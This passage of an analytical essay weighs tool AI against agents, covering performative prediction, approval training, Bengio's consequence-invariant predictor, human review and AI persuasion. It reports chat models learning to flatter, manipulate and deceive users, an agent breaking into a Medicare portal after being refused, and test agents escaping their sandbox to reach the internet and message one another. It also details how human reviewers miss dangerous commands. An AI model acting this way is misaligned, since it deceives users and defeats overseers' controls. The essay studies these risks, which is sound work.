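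An outer loop that selects among trained models could also weaken MONA. The learners in Krueger and colleagues' tests optimised only for the present, as MONA's agents do, but selection still favoured those that invested in the future. If a developer trains ten models with MONA and releases the one that keeps the most customers, long-term effects again influence which model is released.

### How myopic the tools were

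The tools people used were myopic in some of these senses. Language models did not disregard later words, although small ones lost little performance when trained to do so. A frozen model with no stored history had no memory between queries, but any scaffold that kept a log could give it one. The sceptics are right that both guarantees were weaker than they sounded.

The limit on credit was more substantial. Text prediction gave a model no reward for anything that happened after the end of a document, and putting the model in a loop did not change how it had been trained. A loop could still pursue a long-term goal, as in Veedrac's story, but the model had not learned by practice which methods achieved distant results. Training agents on long tasks removes that limit.

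Whether a tool had an incentive to shape its future data depended on how its developers trained and selected it. A model trained on a fixed collection of text and selected using fixed tests had no such incentive, while a recommender selected for its effect on live users could have a strong one, even if each update optimized only for the short term.

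## Whether tools were indifferent to outcomes

A traffic forecast changes the traffic, and a recommender changes what its readers like. These effects do not show that either system prefers some outcomes to others, because a system can have enormous effects without choosing its outputs to produce them. Research on performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the thing it predicts, offers a precise way to distinguish a system's influence on outcomes from a preference among them.

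### One bank, two accurate forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, started from the fact that people act on forecasts. A lender that rates an applicant as risky charges her more interest, and the higher interest makes her more likely to default. Let θ stand for the settings of a model and D(θ) for the data that the world produces once people act on that model's predictions. Then:

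```
performative risk:  PR(θ) = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)
optimal point:      the θ with the lowest PR(θ)
stable point:       a θ that no other settings beat on data from D(θ)
```

A search for the optimal point scores each candidate model on the world that candidate would create. At a stable point, the current model does best when all candidates are scored on the world it created, so retraining on data from that world gives back the same model.

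Suppose a newspaper publishes the chance of a run every morning in the earlier example of the bank whose survival depends on a forecast. If the figure is below 50%, most depositors stay calm and the true chance is 5%. If it is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw and the true chance is 98%. Forecasts of 5% and 98% would therefore each match the true chance they produce. If a run counts as 1 and no run as 0, a forecast p that matches the true chance has an expected squared error of p(1 − p).

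| Published forecast | True chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 |

Both forecasts are stable, but only 98% is optimal, because a nearly certain run is easier to predict than a bank that occasionally fails.

One forecaster is refitted to past data. If it starts by forecasting a 20% chance of a run, runs happen 5% of the time, so its forecast moves to 5% and stays there. If it starts at 70%, it ends at 98%. Refitting never compares these two outcomes. The newspaper selects the other forecaster for its accuracy after publication, by trying different versions and keeping the one with the lowest error. This selection settles on 98% wherever it starts, and so it brings about the run.

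A small change to the example shows which forecaster has a preference. If calm depositors become calmer, so that a low forecast leads to a run only 1% of the time, the error in the calm world falls to 0.0099, below the 0.0196 error in the run. Selection for accuracy now switches to the low forecast. The refitted forecaster that started at 70% still publishes 98% and causes the run just as surely as before, but not because it does better that way. By Kenton and colleagues' test, only the selected forecaster adapts to a change in what its outputs achieve, so the refitted one is indifferent even though it can ruin the bank.

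### When the difference matters

Ordinary retraining is the indifferent kind. It fits a model to the latest data, deploys it, collects new data and fits again, without ever calculating how a change in the model would change the data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model's settings change, γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the settings move away from the best ones, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Roughly, the condition requires that people not react too strongly to small changes in the forecast. Depositors who switch from calm to panic at a single threshold violate it, so the bank can have two stable points.

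If the condition fails, there may be no stable point. In one of the paper's examples, a forecast of at least one half guarantees that an event will not happen, and a lower forecast guarantees that it will. Retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A successful warning follows the same pattern. People heed it and the disaster doesn't happen, so the warning looks mistaken and the next forecast is too low.

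They also showed that, for losses with suitable mathematical properties, stable and optimal points lie close together when people react only weakly to predictions. In that case, a forecaster that ignores its own influence makes nearly the same predictions as one that exploits it. Indifference therefore matters little for a rainfall forecast but a great deal for a trusted adviser, whose readers do what it suggests.

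Engineers may have good commercial reasons to give up a tool's indifference to outcomes. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, pointed out that a stable solution can be far from optimal for whoever deploys the model, and developed methods for reducing performative risk directly. These methods are better for a lender with bad debts, but they involve choosing predictions partly for their effects on the world.

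Nor does a scoring rule that normally rewards honesty solve the problem. Forecasters use "proper" scoring rules, of which squared error is one, because an expert who cannot affect the outcome scores best by reporting exactly what she believes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied what happens when she can affect it. Their own bank example has a smoother response, in which a forecast p leads to a run with probability

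f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each match the true chance once published, since each makes one of the brackets zero. But a forecast of 100% has the lowest expected squared error, at 0.054, compared with 0.09 for 10% or 90%. Publishing it raises the true chance to 94.6%, so it helps to cause the danger and still exaggerates it.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast that earns the best score almost never matches the probability it produces, unless it is completely certain. Errors of more than 5 to 10% were common in their simulations. For yes-or-no questions, Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructed a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate. Oesterheld and colleagues also designed rules for these questions that bring the best-scoring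 forecast as close to the truth as anyone likes, if the forecast has limited influence. They proved that no rule can do this when a question has more than two possible answers, and most questions that people put to an adviser have many more.

A language model that learns only from existing text resembles the refitted forecaster. Selection among models can still remove its indifference to outcomes, and Krueger and colleagues showed in experiments that selection can do the same to myopia. But the chat models that most people used as tools had a more direct source of preferences in their training.

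### Training on approval

After a chat model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on human judgements. People compare pairs of replies, a second network learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chat model to raise the predicted score. Some companies also use feedback from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in their products. Either way, the reward depends on a person's reaction to the reply, so, as Bengio and colleagues observed, this training explicitly rewards outputs for their downstream effects on the people who evaluate them.

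How much this matters depends on what the evaluators do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of readers approve of honest criticism of their business plan. Flattery wins approval from 80% of readers who take it at face value but only 10% of those who check it. If a share c of readers check, flattery's approval rate is

0.8(1 − c) + 0.1c = 0.8 − 0.7c

which is higher than 0.6 whenever c is below about 29%. If more readers check, honesty earns more reward. Careful professional raters can therefore keep training close to the truth criterion that defenders of oracles have in mind. Ordinary users who press a button in passing are less likely to.

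On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become markedly sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It believed that this and other changes, which had each looked helpful alone, had together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

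The release process didn't stop the update. OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small group of users both gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and went ahead. Approval from live users was therefore used twice, as a reward in training and as evidence for release. This diagnosis comes from OpenAI itself, and because several things changed at once, nobody outside the company can say how much of the problem came from the feedback buttons.

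*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment that trained chat models to win positive feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive the users whose approval could be won that way. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, a model could learn to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Extra safety training and filtering by another model helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

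These models gave different answers depending on how a user would respond, and this targeting matters because it was supposed to distinguish agents from oracles. However, the users were simulated, and the researchers had made some of them easy to exploit, so the experiment shows what the incentive can produce but not how often it does so in real products.

Measurements of commercial models show that the milder problem persisted after the rollback. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026) compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. In experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. A company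 that trains on ratings or selects for return visits would therefore reward sycophancy despite the harm it caused.

Feedback within a conversation can also push a model with fixed weights towards gaming its score.

These findings are strong evidence against the claim that chat tools were indifferent to outcomes, but the training process and the finished model need to be considered separately. The training process was not indifferent, since it favoured whatever won approval. A finished model may have learned only a habit of agreeing, and might keep flattering a user who hates flattery. The models that singled out vulnerable users had learned something closer to a strategy. Sycophancy scores alone can't distinguish a habit from a strategy. To do that, researchers would have to change how users respond and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

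Dropping approval as a training signal wouldn't fully solve the problem either. Bengio and colleagues argue that a model that imitates human writing plausibly also imitates human drives, including self-preservation. They therefore tried to design a predictor that would be indifferent to the effects of its answers from the first stage of training onwards.

### Taking consequences out of the training

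Their central requirement is consequence-invariance. Informally, this means that the training objective, the updates and the choice of checkpoint may not reward or rank a predictor based on the consequences of its deployed answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on outcomes, as well as ordinary practices such as keeping the checkpoint that makes the fewest errors in customer use. Developers may record what happens after deployment, but they may use those records only as data for a later training run.

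The ban covers predicted consequences as well as real ones. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk given before the full paper, Bengio (2025) explained that a predictor with no live contact with the world might still predict that a biased answer would persuade its engineers to give it more computing power, which would reduce its future errors. If training counted those anticipated errors, it would reward the bias.

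The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues want it to treat a published answer as an intervention, something that a person sets from outside, and to answer questions such as "how likely is a run if the newspaper publishes 98%?" For the first bank above, it would report that 5% leads to 5% and 98% leads to 98%. The scaffold then looks for a figure q that satisfies

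q = Q(run, if the newspaper publishes q)

where Q is the predictor's estimate. Two figures do. The scaffold chooses between them by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as "prefer the forecast with the lower chance of harm", and publishes 5%. If no figure is consistent, as with the self-defeating warning, the scaffold may publish the one that misses by least. In that example it is 50%, which is wrong by 50 percentage points.

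Unlike the counterfactual Oracle and the original Scientist AI proposal, this design gives readers a figure that accounts for how they will react to it. The system as a whole prefers a calm bank to a bank run, but someone deliberately wrote that preference into a line of code.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of consequence-invariance. They consider a relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and swaps only futures that were equally probable to begin with. A consequence-invariant predictor must give the same answers after such a relabelling. Training must also treat a predictor and its relabelled version the same way, so it can't favour one of them for the future it brings about.

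In one of their examples, a marker on a number line moves one step left or right at a time. The forecast influences the step, and any forecast probability between 25% and 75% becomes the actual probability. A predictor with the secret goal of bringing the marker to +5 could forecast a 75% chance of a step right whenever the marker was to the left of +5, and a 25% chance whenever it was to the right.

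Left and right are mirror images here, so invariance requires

Q(right, at position z) = 1 − Q(right, at position −z)

If the predictor gives 75% at +3, it must give 25% at −3, which pushes the marker away from +5. No consequence-invariant predictor can therefore steer to +5 from every starting position. But it can steer to 0 by giving 25% at +3 and 75% at −3, because the midpoint is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, which they did not analyse. A calm bank and a bank run are not mirror images in any obvious sense, so the formal definition may offer little protection there, and most of it would have to come from the informal ban.

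### Claims and facts

Consequence-invariance deals with rewards but not with imitation, so the design also changes the training data. Before training, software enters direct measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of computations as facts, and almost everything else as claims with a source and date. For example, the false claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards goes in as a true statement that the claim appeared on the Flat Earth Society's website in 2025.

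During training, the predictor has to explain why people said what they said. When someone claims X, it must consider the possibility that X is true, along with other explanations, such as that the speaker was mistaken or wanted something. It therefore learns to estimate how likely unverified claims are to be true, and users can ask for that estimate directly. Someone with a business plan would ask for the probability that "this business will make a profit within two years" is true, rather than for what an adviser would say about the plan. The predictor then explains the flattering advice in its training data instead of imitating it.

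Whether this works is an empirical question. In most fields the dataset would contain few verified facts, so the predictor would have to apply the distinction it learned in mathematics and measured science to politics or personal advice. When an audience member asked Bengio which part might be hardest, he named the risk that statements written as facts would drift from their ordinary meaning. He had arguments that this shouldn't happen but could not rule it out, and he suggested tests comparing the predictor's use of language with a normal model's.

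Bengio and colleagues set requirements for the sorting software but offer no finished algorithm. They also say the predictor should not start from an existing language model, so a developer could not simply convert one of today's chat models. They do think experiments with such conversions would be informative.

### A bound made of two unknowns

A training process that doesn't reward consequences might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The main theorem in *Safety from Honesty* puts an upper limit on the chance of this. It assumes a guardrail that withholds any answer the predictor estimates would raise the chance of a specified harm by more than a set amount. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the chance of that harm beyond an agreed limit, compared with never answering. To get past the guardrail, such a predictor would normally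 have to make many coordinated underestimates of the harm.

The theorem groups predictors into bands with roughly equal training loss and uses two quantities:

- **R_shell** is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random.
- **C_bad** is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band.

At every stage of training, then,

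probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof starts with a single band, where the dangerous fraction is initially at most R_shell and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. After training, the fraction in each band is therefore at most R_shell × C_bad. The overall probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is an average across the bands, so it can't exceed that limit either. With invented numbers, if at most two predictors in a million are dangerous in any band and training multiplies that fraction by at most 50, the overall probability is at most 1 in 10,000.

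Bengio and colleagues think that the real R_shell is far smaller. They imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where serious harm to 100 users would require it to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors in a band would make any given mistake, and the 10,000 mistakes were independent, the fraction that made them all would be

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

They offer no comparable figure for C_bad, but even a value of a million would leave the product at 10^−19,994.

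That number depends entirely on the mistakes being independent, which Bengio and colleagues call a heuristic and the theorem does not assume. Mistakes in neural networks often share a cause. If one predictor in 1,000 treated every warmly worded reply as harmless, that single flaw could produce all 10,000 mistakes. R_shell would then be at least 0.001, and with C_bad at 50 the bound would be at least 5%. Bengio and colleagues respond that such a systematic misreading should conflict with other things the predictor has learned, which would raise its training loss. They also concede that such predictors may not be rare if the errors that matter for harm barely affect the loss.

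Dangerous predictors that are rare before training may not stay rare afterwards. Bengio gave the example of Go in his talk. If only one move in 100 is good and a game takes 100 good moves, a random player has a 10^−200 chance of finding a winning line. But programs trained to win at Go routinely find winning lines, because training rewards winning. In such a case, C_bad would be astronomically large. The safety argument therefore depends on training containing no signal that favours dangerous predictors, directly or by coincidence. Consequence-invariance removes the direct signal. The theorem separately assumes that coincidences stay small, and an informal argument supports that assumption.

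Nobody has measured either factor, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They suggest searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it. The low-loss bands would be the most useful to search, but randomly initialised networks almost never fall within them, so sampling such networks would reveal very little about how many good predictors are dangerous.

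### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound covers only harm that arises from the predictor's misalignment. Bengio and colleagues exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, inputs designed to confuse the system, and interactions between predictors. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the data, and they don't address the safety of agents built from the predictor. They measure danger against the best estimate that the available data support. If those data contain no evidence of a hazard, a perfectly honest predictor will miss it but still count as safe under the theorem.

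Within these limits, they respond to several objections. One is that a system that is good at predicting might learn to make the world more predictable, as in the bank run. They answer that the predictor trains on a fixed dataset, so it gets no reward for changing future data. It also keeps no memory between queries, which makes a long-term plan harder to carry out. This answer is convincing about what training rewards, but less convincing about an internal goal that arises by accident and happens to fit the data. For that case they rely on the rarity argument, whose two factors are unmeasured.

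Another objection is that a predictor may contain information that its answers leave out. Researchers call getting this information out "eliciting latent knowledge", the ELK in the title of Bengio's talk. He conceded that his approach doesn't fully solve the problem, but claimed that with enough data and computing power, a confident "true" or "false" would be trustworthy, while the system might answer "unknown" even when it could have worked out the answer. This may be enough for a guardrail, which can block any action that the predictor does not confidently rate as safe. Most forecasts of harm are uncertain, so he would instead ask about the probability, such as whether the chance of harm is below 1%. That question has a definite answer given the data, even if the question of whether harm will occur does not. But the guarantee holds only in the limit of increasing data and computing power,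 and Bengio and colleagues leave open how close a real system would come.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* criticizes the idea of a passive scientist because correlations in a fixed dataset can fit several causal stories, and nobody can tell which is right without causal assumptions or experiments. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally come before effects and people's descriptions of what caused what are usually right. The author answered that a system relying on human descriptions would be indexing existing knowledge rather than doing science.

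The 2026 design partly avoids this dilemma, because its dataset would include the results of experiments that people have already run, and experiments reveal causes that passive observation often can't. The design would also let the scaffold search databases, run simulations and execute code, provided that training never rewards the predictor for using those calls to steer the world. New experiments are harder to fit in, because the predictor can estimate what each one would reveal, but people or the scaffold have to decide which to run.

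## Whether a human between plan and action made a difference

Leaving a decision to people makes a system safer only if people sometimes reject what it proposes. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky left open what people gain by approving each plan, and Karnofsky's guarantee depends on the answer. Tool AI still has defenders, including Margaryan (2025), who argues in *AI is not an agent* that AI should remain a tool under firm human control but warns that people may come to depend on it too much.

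### Plans people can and can't check

People can check some plans cheaply. A driver who knows the town can see at a glance that a route crosses a closed bridge.

Other plans take a lot of work to check. A programmer who receives a 60-line change to a large program may need an afternoon to work out how it affects the rest. A competent reviewer could find a fault in the change but may not have the time.

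Humans cannot check some plans, such as Yudkowsky's example of a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer. A laboratory could make and test the protein, but that would mean carrying out part of the plan before knowing whether it is safe. Another program could predict how the protein folds, but then people would have to trust that program instead.

Automatic tests make a software change easier to check. But a hundred purchase orders may each look harmless even though nobody can tell what the buyer could build with all the items together.

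### A model of the approval step

Let r be the share of harmful plans that a person examines, and d the chance that an examination finds the harm. If people refuse every plan in which they find harm and accept the rest, the share of harmful plans that go ahead is

1 − r × d

Putting a human between plan and action can make little difference or a large one, depending on how many harmful plans reviewers examine and how often they find the harm. Suppose a program proposes 100 harmful plans among many good ones. If reviewers examine 20 of the harmful plans and find the harm half the time (r = 0.2, d = 0.5), they stop 10 and 90 go ahead. If they examine all 100 and find the harm nine times out of ten (r = 1, d = 0.9), they stop 90 and 10 go ahead.

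Without an approval step, r is zero and all 100 plans go ahead, so r × d is the share that the human stops. This only partly answers Yudkowsky's question, because it leaves out how bad each harmful plan is and how many good plans a wary reviewer rejects. It shows why extra reviewers help little with plans that reviewers can barely check. If d is 0.02, reviewing every plan still lets 98% of the harmful ones through.

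Because r covers only harmful plans, it can differ from the share of all plans that people examine. A bank that examines 5% of payments may see most of the frauds if it picks the odd-looking ones. If a program selects plans by how likely people are to approve them, as Armstrong feared, its harmful plans will tend to look ordinary, and both r and d will fall.

### How often a check finds the harm

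Most of the evidence on whether a human between plan and action made a difference comes from research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of this bias appears to vary by task, interface and accountability.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures and planted errors in some. Workers caught 82% of simple slips such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, both of which they could find by looking at the table on the screen. They caught 31% of the errors that could be found only by understanding the rules for reporting emissions. In the same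 task, d ranged from about 0.8 to 0.3 depending on what the check required.

Beck and colleagues also offered half the workers a chance at a bonus for accuracy, which made no difference. When workers had to correct any figure they rejected, they rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong. Workers with a favourable view of AI missed more errors.

Bad advice can make reviewers worse than they would be alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists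 rated every image, so r was effectively 1 and the whole failure was in d. But the AI was simulated, so the experiment did not test how radiologists work with a real product.

Other experiments found much less deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and cadets at the United States Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice.

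In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample before seeing an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. In another 29, the AI led them to correct a wrong judgement. The 7% understates how often wrong advice changed a correct judgement, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right. Time pressure did not make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

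The choice of participants may explain some of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that suited their work, while five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. The radiologists don't fit this explanation, since mammograms are ordinary work for many of them.

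Better design can raise d. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on bad output if they have to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, as the tumour experts did. Explanations help when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone, but otherwise they can increase over-reliance. Training doesn't seem to be enough. In a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course, but those who received flawed advice from ChatGPT still scored significantly lower than those who received sound advice.

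*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a more encouraging trial, in which 72 physicians worked through six cases. Three of the cases came with seriously flawed advice from ChatGPT. One group also saw the system's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, and it scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Three other language models produced the ratings, so the physicians' checking improved partly because those models had already done some of it.

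### How often anyone looks

A coding assistant that asks permission before each command is an agent with a human approval step added, so it is a useful case for examining whether that step makes a difference. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show whether users review requests carefully, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of them if 97% were harmless.

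Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

In the model, 13.6% is r × d. The command was plainly dangerous, so d, the chance that someone who read it would spot the danger, was probably high. If d was 0.9, then r was about 15%, meaning testers properly examined about 15% of the requests, and less than 6% late in a long session. They may have been less careful than developers at work, since their own code was not at risk. Anthropic also published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. But its usage data suggest that many real users find the requests tiresome too. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests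 switched off, and r is zero while they stay off.

Users seem to pay more attention to whole plans. They reject 39% of the plans that the assistant presents for approval. Some rejections must reflect a preference for another method rather than a danger the user spotted, but they suggest that people do read the plans. This is mildly encouraging for Karnofsky, who wanted people to review a plan before anything happened, not a long series of small commands.

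Reviewers can also run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double each engineer's output, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging). By April 2026, each developer was writing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

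| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Yet developers did not later have to reverse a larger share of changes.

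Losing some human review may have made little difference because it had never stopped many harmful changes. Automated reviewers may also have caught what people no longer looked for, or the harm may have gone unmeasured. He and colleagues point out that reversals do not capture defects, incidents or code that becomes hard to maintain, and they treat their results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. People who did review AI-labelled changes were not obviously careless, since those changes received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

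Human review protects less as the volume of code grows, even when each reviewer is as careful as before. Suppose that only commented reviews count as examinations and that they find half the harmful changes they cover. At the earlier comment rate of 39%, about 80 of every 100 harmful changes would get past the human reviewers. If volume grows 3.1 times and the harmful share stays the same, about 250 of 310 harmful changes would get past them with equally thorough review. The fall in the comment rate to 21% raises that to about 277, so most of the increase comes from the faster production of code.

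### When the plan comes with an argument

Most of these reviewers saw a suggestion with little or no argument for it. But a tool that only gives advice can also argue for its advice, and recent experiments suggest that AI systems do this very well.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

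The debaters moved people 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI systems also beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points and, in a later experiment, professional canvassers by 5.9. Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching against the AI that had beaten them, but afterward they were still 4.1 points behind.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote replies of about 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuasion also depended more on the number of factual claims than on their accuracy, and listeners mostly couldn't tell which claims were true. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation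 was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

In the final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI therefore had a large effect on how much real money people gave, even though it could only write to them.

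These systems had instructions to persuade, whereas a predictor that is truly indifferent to outcomes would have no reason to argue for its plan. The results matter more for tools without that indifference, such as chat models that developers have trained to win approval, and for tools whose owners have something to sell. The participants were also discussing policies or a charity, not checking a plan for faults. A driver can see that a bridge is closed, however persuasive the argument for crossing it. Persuasion is likely to lower d most when checking is difficult or impossible, as it was for Yudkowsky's despairing patient, who had only the program's prediction that he would die.

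### What an inattentive reviewer still adds

Defenders can reply that the model leaves out some benefits of human approval. Even someone who approves plans without reading them limits how fast the system can act, delays each action, leaves a record and could still refuse. A persuasive system weakens some of these benefits more than others.

A limit on speed holds up well, and slowing the conversation also removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters. But the slower AI was still about as persuasive as the debaters, which leaves plenty of room for manipulation. The limit also lasts only as long as an organisation is willing to wait. The company that He and colleagues studied eventually began sending some changes through automated review and approval, bypassing the human queue.

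Delay helps if persuasion wears off before anyone acts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's average effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they contacted participants again five to ten months later. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. They did not measure either effect after a day or a week, a more realistic time for someone to spend considering a plan. A short delay is therefore more useful for getting a second opinion than for letting the first reviewer's enthusiasm fade.

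A record of the review is useful even if the AI fooled the reviewer. Colleagues can use it to find out what happened and stop the same plan from succeeding again, particularly if it includes the arguments as well as the final approval. But it cannot prevent the first harm, and is of little use if that harm is irreversible.

The ability to refuse is the most vulnerable to persuasion, because persuasion works directly on the person who has it. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, just under half (48%) supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. An organisation could protect its power to refuse by giving the final decision to someone who sees the plan but never talks to the system that proposed it. This works only if that person can check the plan independently. If a protein sequence can't be verified, even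 a reviewer who has heard no arguments for it must either refuse it without evidence of harm or take it on trust.

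## How much is given up when agents replace tools

Even a reviewer who misses some harmful plans catches others, and that protection is lost when an agent acts without review. The loss is the harm that agents do minus the harm that tools do in real use, including harm that results from careless reviewers and flattering chat models.

### One research task, three arrangements

Suppose a researcher wants figures on a country's medical spending. She can ask a model where to find them, then look them up herself. She can put the same model in a loop that searches the web and opens files for her. Or she can run that loop with a model trained on thousands of long research tasks and rewarded for correct answers.

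| Property | Model that a person consults | Same model in a scaffold | Model trained on long tasks by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of planning from action | The person carries out each step, perhaps without much thought | Code carries out the steps, within the limits its programmer set | Code carries out the steps, and the model has practised getting results despite obstacles |
| Myopia | No memory between queries and no credit for distant results | The log provides a memory, but the model's training is unchanged | The log provides a memory, and training credits early steps for a late success |
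| Outcome indifference | Mostly intact after text prediction, weaker after training on approval | The model is unchanged, but the loop steers towards the user's goal | Training selects outputs for their results |

How much safety is lost by moving to agents depends on the difference in expected harm between the first and third columns, which defenders of tools need to be large. The move involves two changes that developers can make separately. Adding a scaffold gives the model a memory and the means to act, while outcome-based training changes what the model is good at and inclined to do. For example, a Go program that learned from wins and losses but only displays its moves for a person to play has had the training without the scaffold.

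The table compares properties and says nothing about how much harm follows from losing them. Three incidents from 2026 give some idea.

### What agents did in 2026

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails released in November, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Australia's deputy prime minister said that the agent had chosen to "scale the fence" when the portal blocked its access to some information. He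 called the impact relatively minor.

A system that only gave advice could not have done this alone. At worst it could have told the researcher how to get at the files, and she would have had to break into a government website herself to finish routine research, which few people would do. Separating planning from action would therefore have stopped the breach, provided a person carried out the steps. Someone who only clicked to approve the agent's commands might have allowed it, just as most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command. Outcome indifference would also have helped, because a system that only estimates what the public record shows gains nothing by getting around a refusal.

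The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, was much larger. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company was testing its models on 898 difficult security problems, including 198 that none of them had solved. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. Some began looking for solutions in other companies' systems. The unsolved problems made up 93% of those the agents discussed on their improvised message board.

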